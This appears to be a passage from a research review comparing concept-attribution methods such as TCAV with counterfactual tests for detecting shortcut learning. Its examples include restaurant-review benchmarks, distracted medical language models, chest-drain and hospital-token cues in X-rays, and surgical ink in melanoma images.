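Neither correlation for TCAV was statistically significant. Three versions of another method, which fits a concept bottleneck model to imitate the classifier, were also inconsistent. The best scored 0.71 on faces and −0.62 on objects and scenes.

These correlations are imprecise because each comes from only eleven classifiers. If we treat the classifiers as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.51 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.85, and about −0.39 to 0.75 for TCAV's 0.27. The true correlation for TCAV on faces could therefore be fairly strong.

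More importantly, nobody scored the block itself. A falling average shows that the listed concepts matter less to the output, but not what has replaced them. A classifier that had simply learned less would probably show a similar fall. An auditor who saw weaker scores for smiles and eyeglasses would still not know about the block.

A correlation also describes a trend across models, but an auditor usually has only one model. Because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, it doesn't provide a threshold below which a model should cause concern. Even if Hide and Seek passed this test perfectly, an auditor could still be unable to tell whether their classifier is faulty.

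The comparison may also have been unfair to TCAV, because standard TCAV scores don't measure the size of an effect. The score for "smiling" would stay the same even if the effect shrank by 90% in every image.

### Counterfactual tests as the yardstick

Hide and Seek is a counterfactual test, because it removes a concept from the image and runs the model again. For the paper's other main result, the researchers used a similar test as the standard. They blacked out each concept's labelled region, ranked concepts by how much the output changed, and treated that ranking as correct. Across three networks and both collections, Hide and Seek's rankings had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.62 with the standard, compared with 0.03 to 0.32 for TCAV. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between their method and the standard might inflate Hide and Seek's score, and they ran the experiment with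 coloured blocks to address this.

The other studies depend on counterfactual tests too. Adebayo and colleagues used one to decide which models were faulty, and Sun and colleagues used one to choose which images to score. A concept score in such a study can at best agree with the counterfactual test, even where the test is wrong, so these experiments cannot show which approach is better.

Planted cues also make counterfactual tests easier. Researchers can add a tag to a test image with the same code that put it on the training images, so the edit is exact. A hospital that wants to add or remove a drain must use pasting or a generative model, both of which can introduce errors. The experiments show how well concept scores match an almost perfect counterfactual test, but not whether the scores are better or worse than the imperfect test a hospital could run.

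Like TCAV, these counterfactual tests require the tester to name the cue first. The spurious score identified models that relied on the tag because Adebayo and colleagues knew which tag to add.

When the auditor knows the cue, a direct test can catch a shortcut that concept attribution misses. Adding blur to the images exposed the faulty models, while TCAV missed them even with "blur" on its list of concepts. Hide and Seek might not have helped either, because it cannot score properties such as lighting that have no specific location in the image. An auditor who suspects blur, exposure or a scanner's image processing can often apply the change to the whole image with ordinary software, and has little reason to rely on a concept score instead.

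## Comparisons on text classifiers and language models

A sentence is easier to edit than an X-ray. Someone can change "friendly waiter" to "rude waiter" in a restaurant review without using a generative model, altering the rest of the review, or leaving visible signs of the edit. Researchers have used such edits to run counterfactual tests on large collections of text. They then check how well each explanation method estimates the measured effects without seeing the edited text.

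This is a fairer test of concept attribution than most experiments with planted cues. The concepts, such as food quality, are relevant to the model's task, and the scoring rewards roughly correct estimates of an effect, even a moderate one.

### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) started with 2,299 reviews from the restaurant booking site OpenTable. Paid workers edited them so that the food, service, noise or ambiance became good, became bad or went unmentioned, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for these four aspects, and five gave it a star rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the change the worker intended.

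The star ratings show how much weight each aspect deserves, and the edits show how much weight a model gives it. These are the average effects, in stars, for BERT, an older language model that the researchers had trained to predict the rating:

| Change from bad to good | Rise in people's ratings | Rise in BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
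| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned. But BERT gave service about 45% more weight than people did, so it relies too heavily on a cue that deserves some weight. No comparable table exists for chest drains.

They then tested seven explanation methods. For each edit, the true effect is a list of five changes, one for the probability of each star rating. The error in direction is 0 if the estimated list points the same way as the true one, 1 if the two are unrelated, and 2 if they are opposite. The error in size compares only how large the two lists are. These are the results for BERT:

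| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Finds another review with the desired labels and compares outputs | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model that predicts the output from the four labels | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | Erases the concept from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with different labels | 0.72 | 0.62 |
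| CausaLM | Retrains the language model to lose the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Takes the sensitivity along a CAV | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides the output among several CAVs | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | — | 1.00 | 0.67 |

TCAV did no better than guessing on direction and worse than guessing on size. When the model only had to separate good reviews from bad ones, TCAV's error on size was 0.30, compared with 0.52 for guessing, but it still did no better than guessing on direction.

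The comparison was somewhat unfair to TCAV. Its CAV for food separated reviews that mention the food from reviews that don't, but many of the edits changed the food from good to bad. Both versions mention food, so the CAV does not represent the change. TCAV also was not given the direction of each edit, whereas matching, S-Learner and CONEXP were. Both problems would be less serious in an audit for chest drains, because a drain is either present or absent.

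INLP had the same handicaps but the lowest error in direction for BERT. Like TCAV, it starts from a linear classifier that detects the concept, but it removes what the classifier finds and compares the outputs, whereas TCAV measures the slope. The BERT result favours scores that remove part of the "drain" direction over ones that only measure sensitivity to it. The advantage wasn't consistent, since INLP's error in direction was 1.00 for GPT-2, another older language model.

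### Training a second model to predict the effects

None of the seven methods learned from edited reviews. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a second model to imitate the first on both ordinary reviews and reviews with one aspect changed. In one version, the imitator reads the original review followed by a marker such as "food becomes bad", and learns to give the output that the first model gives for the edited review. In another, the researchers reserve part of the imitator's activations for food and replace it with the same part from a review where the food is bad.

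With 19,684 training pairs based on human edits, the combined error in direction and size for BERT was 0.45, down from the previous best of 0.74. S-Learner hardly improved when given the same edited reviews, so the gain probably came from learning to imitate the model's response to edits, not just from more data. The imitators also predicted star ratings about as well as the original models, and Wu and colleagues suggest using them as replacements.

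The imitator is of limited use in an audit when thousands of edited texts are available, because the auditor can run the original model on them and measure its reliance directly. It is more useful with pairs of real reviews that happen to agree on every labelled aspect except one, where the version with markers had an error of 0.63. In chest X-rays, such pairs would have to include patients with a drain and no pneumothorax, the same rare patients that matched groups need.

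### Texts generated from a known causal model

Human edits are an imperfect standard. When two workers made the same change to the same review, the majority ratings of their versions usually differed by no more than one star, but improving the service described in a review raises its rating by only about one star. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the workers with a set of equations and a language model so that they could control how each text was generated.

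They built three tasks:

- *Workplace violence:* A model reads an interview between a nurse and a personnel officer and predicts whether the nurse has experienced no violence, verbal violence or physical violence.
- *Disease detection:* A model reads a post from a medical forum and chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza.
- *CV screening:* A model reads a job applicant's personal statement and grades the applicant on a three-level scale.

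For each task, equations determine how the concepts affect one another. In the nurse interviews, for example:

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

The result is rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. Gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and race is 0 for an African American nurse. If the noise is 0.7, an African American man gets 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, the code for the psychiatric department. GPT-4o then writes the interview from the full list of concepts, a short description of the person and a template. The model runs without randomness, so the same inputs always produce the same text.

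To make the counterfactual version, the researchers change one concept, recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again, keeping the noise, description and template the same. If the nurse becomes a woman, the department score falls to 1.1, which rounds to 1, the code for the intensive care unit. One published pair shows this change, from a male psychiatric nurse to a female intensive care nurse.

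The measured effect of gender therefore includes any effect of the department. A model that ignored gender but used the department would still appear to respond to gender. This is like asking how an X-ray would have looked if nobody had inserted a drain. LIBERTy is a good test of whether explanations recover total effects, but it gives less direct evidence about whether a model relies on one cue.

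Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five language models on 3,247 pairs of texts. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on the tasks, and gave Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o only instructions. Their main error measure averages the error in direction, the error in size and a combination of the two. They also measured how often a method correctly ranked two changes by the size of their effect on a class's probability.

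| Method | Average error | Comparisons in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 69% |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 69% |
| Matching with a general sentence model | 0.49 | 65% |
| Matching with a pretrained DeBERTa, not trained on the task | 0.51 | 64% |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 49% |
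| Erasing the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 46% |

The researchers could apply erasure only to disease detection and to the three trained models, so the figures for erasure are not strictly comparable with the rest.

The best method finds the three most similar texts that have the desired value of the concept, and averages the explained model's outputs on them. It measures similarity with a DeBERTa model trained on the same task, which has therefore learned which differences matter. This probably makes the method look better than it is when DeBERTa is also the model being explained. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, but 0.48 for GPT-4o.

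Even matching can miss an important cue. Race was third in the researchers' list of the three concepts with the largest effects on GPT-4o's grading of applicants, but the list produced by matching had age instead of race.

### Where concept attribution came in LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues tested concept attribution by combining ConceptSHAP with CAVs. They used it only to rank concepts by their overall importance to the three trained models, because it is mainly a method for whole datasets. Each ranking can be checked by taking every pair of concepts and seeing whether the one with the larger true effect ranks higher. Across the three models and three tasks, there are 210 such pairs:

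| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Matching, with a model trained on the task | 183 (87%) |
| Edits by a language model | 121 (58%) |
| ConceptSHAP with CAVs | 88 (42%) |

A random ranking would get about half of the pairs right, so ConceptSHAP's rankings had no value here. It did worst on disease detection, with 21 of 63 pairs correct. Concepts such as race and department are never absent, which makes it unclear what a CAV for them should separate. This might explain the poor results on those concepts, but not on disease detection, because a symptom can be absent.

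A better defense of ConceptSHAP is that it divides the model's predictive performance among the concepts, and a concept can contribute little to accuracy while having a large effect on the output. Plain TCAV might have done better, though its results on the restaurant reviews give little reason to think so.

Matching compares the model's outputs on different real inputs, so it is closer to a counterfactual test with matched groups than to concept attribution. Its success on both benchmarks supports testing outputs directly. But edits by a language model are also a counterfactual test, and they did poorly on LIBERTy, although earlier work had found them better than matching on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues think the results differ because a language model edits text much as a person would, which helps when human edits are the standard.

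Part of the error may also come from what the editor changed. The researchers told it to keep the concept's causes fixed but let its effects vary. They describe this as the best of four instructions, but in their comparison, an instruction to keep every other concept fixed had a slightly lower error (0.54 compared with 0.57). Edits that change only gender could correctly measure the model's reliance on gender and still score badly against a standard that includes the department.

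The same texts show how strongly each model responds to a concept. Changing a nurse's age shifted GPT-4o's class probabilities by a total of 0.30, while the equations implied a shift of 1.15. Toker and colleagues say models respond weakly to race, gender and age because training makes them less biased. That may explain some cases, but Llama responded about equally weakly to all seven concepts in the nurse interviews, including department and seniority. GPT-4o also responded more strongly to a nurse's race than the equations implied.

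### Distracting details in medical questions

Most of the concepts in these benchmarks should have some effect on the answer. Other researchers have tested how language models respond to details that should not change the answer.

Schmidt and colleagues gave ChatGPT the cases from five earlier experiments on bias with 265 medical residents. Overall, ChatGPT and the residents were equally accurate. When the case itself contained a distraction, such as a salient misleading finding or a disruptive patient, accuracy fell by 12% for the residents, 9% for ChatGPT 3.5 and 21% for ChatGPT 4.0. Having recently seen a similar case lowered the residents' accuracy by 15% but did not affect ChatGPT.

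*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) added one irrelevant sentence to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The sentence used a term from one of the wrong answers, either in a non-medical sense or about someone other than the patient. In one question, the patient's aunt mentions a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o diagnosed the patient with low blood sugar and cited the candy as support.

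Accuracy fell by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of sentence. The proprietary models lost about 4% on average and the general open models about 11%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were among the most robust. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect.

In another question, GPT-4o called a joke about a mystery novel a "hint". This may be a kind of shortcut. Exam writers rarely include a sentence for no reason, so a model trained on many exam questions could learn to treat every detail as relevant. That approach would fail in a conversation with a real patient.

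Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, made a harder version called MedQA-TD. For each question, they generated many distracting sentences and kept the one that most favoured a wrong answer when they tried it on another model. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the questions and judged that none of the sentences changed the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 25% expected from guessing:

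| Model | Original questions | Vishwanath and colleagues' distractors | MedQA-TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 54.5 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.0 | 49.7 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 50.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 77.5 | 70.0 | 57.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 51.5 | 39.4 | 29.1 |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.4 | 46.3 | 31.5 |
| Phi-4 | 70.9 | 63.4 | 50.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.3 | 65.2 | 51.9 |
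| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 74.6 | 65.5 | 55.1 |

The last column shows how badly a single sentence can mislead these models, not how often an ordinary irrelevant remark would. All nine are small open models. Much of the evidence on proprietary models comes from versions that have since been replaced. In Vishwanath and colleagues' tests, models with higher accuracy on the original questions also tended to lose less accuracy, so current models may well be harder to distract.

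Adding any text can change an answer, so these tests need a control, as do tests that paste a drain into an X-ray. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) compared repeating evidence a model had already seen with inserting irrelevant text. Neither adds diagnostic information, but the model's next response differed between the two in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. Misleading evidence had a clearer effect, lowering final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points. It shifted the models towards the wrong diagnosis even when they already had enough evidence for the right one.

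### Changing the evidence and keeping the rest

A model can also fail by ignoring the evidence that should decide the case. Psychologists call fixation on a familiar solution the Einstellung effect. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025) introduced medical scenarios designed to exploit it, and *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built a much larger test from pairs of cases.

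Each of their 5,383 pairs has a control case and a trap case. The trap keeps most of the patient's story but replaces the findings that distinguish the correct diagnosis from a close competitor, so that the competitor becomes correct. This is like erasing the pneumothorax from an X-ray and leaving the drain. The main measure is:

bias trap rate = (pairs where the model repeats the control diagnosis for the trap) / (pairs where it gets the control right)

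If a model diagnoses 80 of 100 control cases correctly and gives the same diagnosis for 32 of the matching traps, its bias trap rate is 40%. Four doctors checked 1,500 of the pairs, and 96.1% met all their criteria.

Chen and colleagues tested ten general models, five medical models and two systems of agents. The leading models were accurate on the control cases, but the traps often misled them. GPT-5 did not mention the decisive findings in more than 35% of its errors. In the rest, it mentioned them but either analysed them too little or still argued for the original diagnosis.

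A high bias trap rate does not identify a shortcut, because the test never changes the findings that the two cases share. The model might give too much weight to one of those findings, or it might not have learned what distinguishes the two diseases. An auditor would still have to vary the suspected cue to determine which explanation is right.

### Misleading prompts in radiology

RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a 2026 study by Dietrich and colleagues of 400 radiology questions, half of them with images. Five reasoning models and five non-reasoning models answered each question in its ordinary form and with three kinds of misleading prompt. These were their average accuracies:

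| Prompt | Text only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| A salient but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| A suggestion that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| A confident statement in the style of an expert | 63.7% | 14.6% |

Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The models scored below that on the image questions with all three misleading prompts, which suggests the prompts steered them towards particular wrong answers. The models also did worse on the image questions to begin with. Like the residents who knew less about the relevant diseases, they may have followed the misleading information because they had less other information to rely on.

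The salient fact reduced accuracy the least on both text and image questions. Asking the models to look for misleading cues before answering recovered 5.6 percentage points of accuracy on text questions and 15.8 on image questions. Showing them one example of the error recovered 4.0 and 24.9 points, respectively. Neither method fully restored accuracy.

Whether it is wrong to follow a confident statement depends on who usually makes it. A radiologist's opinion is good evidence in most hospitals, and a model that ignored it completely would lose useful information. The study shows that the models rely on such statements, but it can't show how much weight they deserve because the statements were always misleading.

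### A cue that predicts the answer but goes unused

Finding a strongly predictive cue in a dataset does not prove that a model uses it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied benchmarks for judges, which are language models that read the log of a task another model (the agent) failed and identify the step where the task went wrong.

In one set of 311 logs, the benchmark's creators had inserted an error at a single step in each log. As a side effect, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of them. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the faulty step 99.7% of the time without using the content of the text.

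GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored only 56% to 59%, so they were evidently not following this rule. To test them directly, Xu and Gao added a bland sentence to every later step, which moved the end of the reasoning to step 30 without moving the error. Only one of the 536 correct answers that had matched the cue moved to step 30, and accuracy fell by at most 2.6 percentage points.

Removing the reasoning altogether, a cruder test, lowered the three judges' accuracy by 42 to 46 points. This drop would be a misleading measure of whether the judges used the place where the reasoning stopped, because removing the reasoning also removes the evidence of the mistake.

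After training on the benchmark's own labels, versions of two smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, scored 99.7% to 100%. When the researchers filled the later steps with reasoning related to the task, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 98 to 99 points and Qwen3-8B lost 31 to 36. Before this training, the same change had lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 4.5 points.

Yet the trained judges rarely followed the cue to its new position. At most 8.4% of any judge's answers moved to step 30, and its other wrong answers were other steps after the error. A test that counted only answers that followed the cue would have missed most of this reliance. The spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used has the same weakness, because it counts only images that switch to the cue's class. An auditor should also record how much accuracy falls when the cue moves.

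### Attribution on the distracting details themselves

There seems to be no published study that runs concept attribution on the medical cases with distracting details. The nearest is the work by Hong and colleagues, who scored whole sentences. They stopped the model from using one sentence at a time and measured the change in its lead for the answer it preferred:

influence = (lead with the sentence) − (lead without it)

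The most influential sentence was sometimes the distractor, but in ordinary questions it was often a key finding. A sentence's influence therefore did not show whether it was a distractor or a key finding, just as a concept score cannot show whether a model's reliance on that concept is legitimate.

They therefore also checked whether the sentence fits the case, by comparing the model's activations for the sentence alone with its activations for the rest of the case. When a distractor had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, it was the worst-fitting sentence in 78% to 93% of cases. In ordinary questions, the most influential sentence was the worst-fitting one only 12% to 13% of the time, slightly less than chance.

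Their method, EXCISE, blocks the most influential sentence only if it fits badly with the rest of the text. On MedQA-TD, it raised the accuracy of three models by 16.7 to 22.8 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy on the original questions by 1.5 to 2.1 points. It is likely to work less well on the distracting features that mislead doctors, such as a statin in a case of muscle weakness or a drain in an X-ray of a collapsed lung. These fit naturally into the case, whereas a remark about an aunt's parrot has nothing to do with the patient.

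We therefore do not know whether a concept score for "takes a statin" would be higher in the cases where the statin misleads a model, or whether a low score would mean that the statin would not mislead it. The existing tests are poorly suited to answering these questions because Vishwanath and colleagues gave every question its own distracting sentence, so few specific concepts recur often enough to train a CAV. Outside researchers also usually cannot see the activations of proprietary models.

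An experiment with an open model would be fairly simple. Researchers could write a few hundred cases of muscle weakness with different causes, add a statin to half of the cases with each cause, and train a CAV for the statin. They could then compare each case's concept score with the change in the model's diagnosis when they delete the statin.

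## Published shortcut cases and what uncovered them

In most published cases, the cue got into the data by accident and somebody had to discover it, whereas experimenters who plant a cue already know what to look for. Eight well-documented cases therefore provide a more realistic test of debugging methods. Concept attribution did not provide the first evidence in any of them. That evidence came from worse performance at another hospital, reviews of the model's errors, comparisons of similar patients, heatmaps, data screening or changes to the cue.

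### Failure at another hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system in Indiana.

Pneumonia was the label on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays, so a model could predict the diagnosis well by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. About 92% of the test patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. For a yes-or-no rule like this one, the AUC is the average of those two shares, or about 0.86.

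The researchers could have found signs of the shortcut without the third hospital. The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone. Recognising the hospital cannot help the network rank patients from the same hospital, so the gap between these figures and the combined AUC of 0.931 suggests how much that recognition contributed.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in every training set but varied how many of the cases came from each hospital system. When both systems had equal rates, AUC was 0.739 on the familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, AUC rose to 0.899 on the familiar hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the imbalance caused the shortcut. Yet the original network had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on either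 system alone (0.725 and 0.756). A model with a shortcut may therefore still be the best one available, though the Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 pneumonia cases.

The cue was partly a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have been enough, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. Another network identified the hospital for over 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, and on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

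DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a more extreme version of the problem. Following the approach of several published COVID-19 models, they trained on positive X-rays from an online collection and negative ones from a single American hospital. AUC fell from 0.992 on X-rays from the training sources to 0.76 on X-rays from new sources. When they trained on positive and negative X-rays from the same region, AUC still fell from 0.995 to 0.70.

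Because a fall in AUC does not identify the cue, DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps and generated images to find candidates, including the left-right markers and the position of the patient's shoulders, then edited these directly. In one pair of X-rays, swapping the markers lowered the model's log-odds of COVID-19 for the positive image from 10.0 to 4.4, a larger change than swapping random patches produced. The corresponding probability fell from 99.995% to 98.8%, so a test that counted only changed diagnoses would have recorded no effect.

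Testing a model at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues point out that if COVID-19 is more common in one sex at both hospitals, a network that recognises sex will do well at both. Zech and colleagues give the example of portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. A model that associates these scanners with pneumonia might work in many hospitals but give doctors little new information.

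Zech and colleagues studied a simulated screening task, not a model in use. It is less clear whether the COVID-19 models were in use. Imaging Technology News reported that several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought such models were rarely or never used clinically.

### Missed diagnoses and matched patients

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues uncovered the chest-drain shortcut by having a radiologist review the errors of a network that reproduced a well-known chest X-ray model. Many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was present in each test image with a pneumothorax. AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall AUC of 0.87, which matched the published result, did not show this gap because 80% of the cases had a drain.

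The gap does not prove that the network relied on drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that images with drains also had high-quality diagnostic labels, which could raise the AUC for that group. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence from two datasets. Its pneumothorax model was more confident when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Better labels would not explain the higher confidence for patients without one.

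Reviewing errors doesn't require anyone to list the cue in advance. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that it depends on the reviewer spotting a pattern and could miss a rare but dangerous one.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) showed that networks could use a hip X-ray to predict all 19 patient and hospital variables tested, and could identify the scanner model almost perfectly. They then tested a fracture network on groups of patients with and without fractures, matched on more and more of these variables.

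| Patients matched on | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables, including scanner and urgency of the order | 0.52 |

On the last group, the network did no better than chance. This is good evidence that it had relied on something other than the fracture, but it does not show that the scanner was responsible, because the researchers added all the hospital variables at once. Some of these variables probably reflect a doctor's suspicions. For example, a doctor who expects a fracture is more likely to mark the order as urgent. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, better than the network did from the image.

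Badgeley and colleagues also ran the test on another team's hip-fracture network, which had an AUC of 0.99 on both random and matched patients. They had fewer variables to match on, so the network may have relied on something they did not check. Still, the result shows that matching does not make every model look faulty.

### A tag on photographs of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both were accurate on horses, but the heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the bottom-left corner of some photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag there naming their source.

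Editing the images confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag, as the heatmaps had suggested. Cutting out the tag made its "horse" predictions much less confident, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The neural network's predictions on the horse pictures barely changed, although its training data contained the same tags.

The neural network had a different shortcut, using the padding around photographs to recognise aeroplanes. Developers often add padding to make photographs square, and on aeroplane pictures it was usually a plain blue that continued the sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the shortcut, and found it only after a program grouped similar heatmaps. Changing the padding then strongly affected the output.

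### Cues that researchers changed directly

Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin with a surgical marker before removing a suspicious mole. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier, already approved as a medical device in Europe, on photographs of the same 130 lesions with and without ink. The ink raised the number of harmless moles wrongly classified as melanoma from 17 to 58, out of 107.

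This is an unusually good counterfactual test because the ink was real, so editing software could not have introduced errors. It also shows why an auditor should not rely on AUC. The ink raised the melanoma scores and pushed many moles over the threshold for a diagnosis, but AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, so a cue that added the same amount to every score would not change it.

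The researchers also cropped the images to remove the ink, which left only three false alarms. Clean skin had produced 17, so cropping must have removed other distractions too. Comparing clean and inked skin is therefore a better way to measure the ink's effect. The shortcut likely arose because melanomas had more ink in the training images, but the researchers offered this only as a possibility.

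Shortcuts also occur outside medicine and photographs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions a factory model that judged sheet metal by production speed when it should have used the forces applied to the metal. Two papers from 2026 give more detailed examples.

In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that identify the app or malware behind encrypted internet traffic without decrypting it. They screened 19 public datasets for packet fields closely associated with the correct answer, then used expert knowledge to judge which were suspicious. Addresses and port numbers ranked highly in all three kinds of task. On one dataset, randomising addresses and ports lowered a recent neural network's accuracy from 88.5% to 78.2%. Randomising server names instead raised it slightly, to 89.8%.

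The screening takes little compute because it needs no model, but it cannot show what a model uses. Wang and colleagues argue that any field used as a shortcut must be associated with the answer. This is true of a field used on its own, but two fields that are uninformative separately can determine the answer when combined. Wang and colleagues also warn against removing every suspicious field. A server name may be sound evidence of which app is running, but malware can change the servers it contacts.

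Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained policies on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. Unlike in the other cases, the researchers created this association deliberately, following an earlier study. They then gave the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. A policy called π0 succeeded in 70% of trials with the pairings used in training. With the pairings swapped, it attempted the task that matched the camera angle in 99% of trials and never succeeded at the instructed task.

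A similar problem appeared on a real robot. During training, a purple cup went on the left with a blue towel in the background, and a green cup went on the right without the towel. One policy succeeded in every trial with familiar combinations and failed in every trial where the cues contradicted the instruction. When only the cup colour differed, it followed the cue in 17.5% of the contradictory trials.

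The training data did not determine the result. In the simulated test, SmolVLA, a smaller policy, never followed the camera angle, but it succeeded in only 10% of the crossed trials. An auditor who looked only at the success rate would have mistaken its general weakness in unfamiliar conditions for a shortcut.

### The cases side by side

Pahde and colleagues distinguish artifacts with a clear location, such as rulers, from those without one, such as a slight colour shift. In the table, a "visible" cue is one that someone can point to in the input, and a "diffuse" cue is spread across it. A cue is on a plausible list if a domain expert might have named it before seeing the model fail.

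| Task and cue | Size of the failure | First evidence | Status of the model | Visible or diffuse | On a plausible list? | Editable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: hospital | AUC 0.931 at familiar hospitals, 0.815 elsewhere | Test at another hospital | Research | Both | Yes | Token only |
| Hip fracture: scanner and other variables | AUC 0.77, or 0.52 on matched patients | Matched patients | Research | Mostly diffuse | Yes | Hardly |
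| Melanoma: surgical ink | False alarms rose from 17 to 58 of 107 | Ink drawn on the skin | Approved in Europe | Visible | Yes | Yes |
| Pneumothorax: chest drain | AUC 0.94 with a drain, 0.77 without | Review of errors | Research | Visible | Yes | With difficulty |
| COVID-19: markers and position | AUC 0.992 on familiar sources, 0.76 on new ones | Test at other hospitals | Research copy; a similar model was in hospitals | Both | Partly | Markers easily, position roughly |
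| Horses: source tag | Adding the tag turned a car into a horse | Heatmaps | Research | Visible | Doubtful | Yes |
| Aeroplanes: padding | Strong effect on the output | Grouped heatmaps | Research | Diffuse | No | Yes |
| Network traffic: addresses and ports | 88.5% accurate with them, 78.2% with random ones | Screening of the data | Research | Visible | Yes | Yes |
| Robot: camera angle | Success fell from 70% to 0% | Crossed cue and instruction | Research | Diffuse | Yes | Yes |

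### What an audit might have caught

Nobody ran both kinds of audit on these models before release, so any claim about what would have worked is an inference from the properties in the table.

Surgical ink is the easiest of these shortcuts to find. A dermatologist could have suggested it, and a developer could have tested for it by collecting inked images to train a CAV, or by drawing on skin and comparing the model's predictions before and after. Either method would probably have caught the shortcut. The before-and-after comparison would also have shown how many extra false alarms to expect, which a TCAV score cannot measure.

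Concept attribution could probably have flagged the chest drain shortcut, but with a considerable risk of error, because drains and pneumothorax were correlated in the data. The auditor would also have needed drain labels. These now exist for the SIIM-ACR collection, but the network that labelled drains in CheXpert for Kina and Petersen had an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 test images. A counterfactual test would have been difficult in 2019, before the diffusion editors that later studies used, but the auditor could have compared real patients with and without drains, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did.

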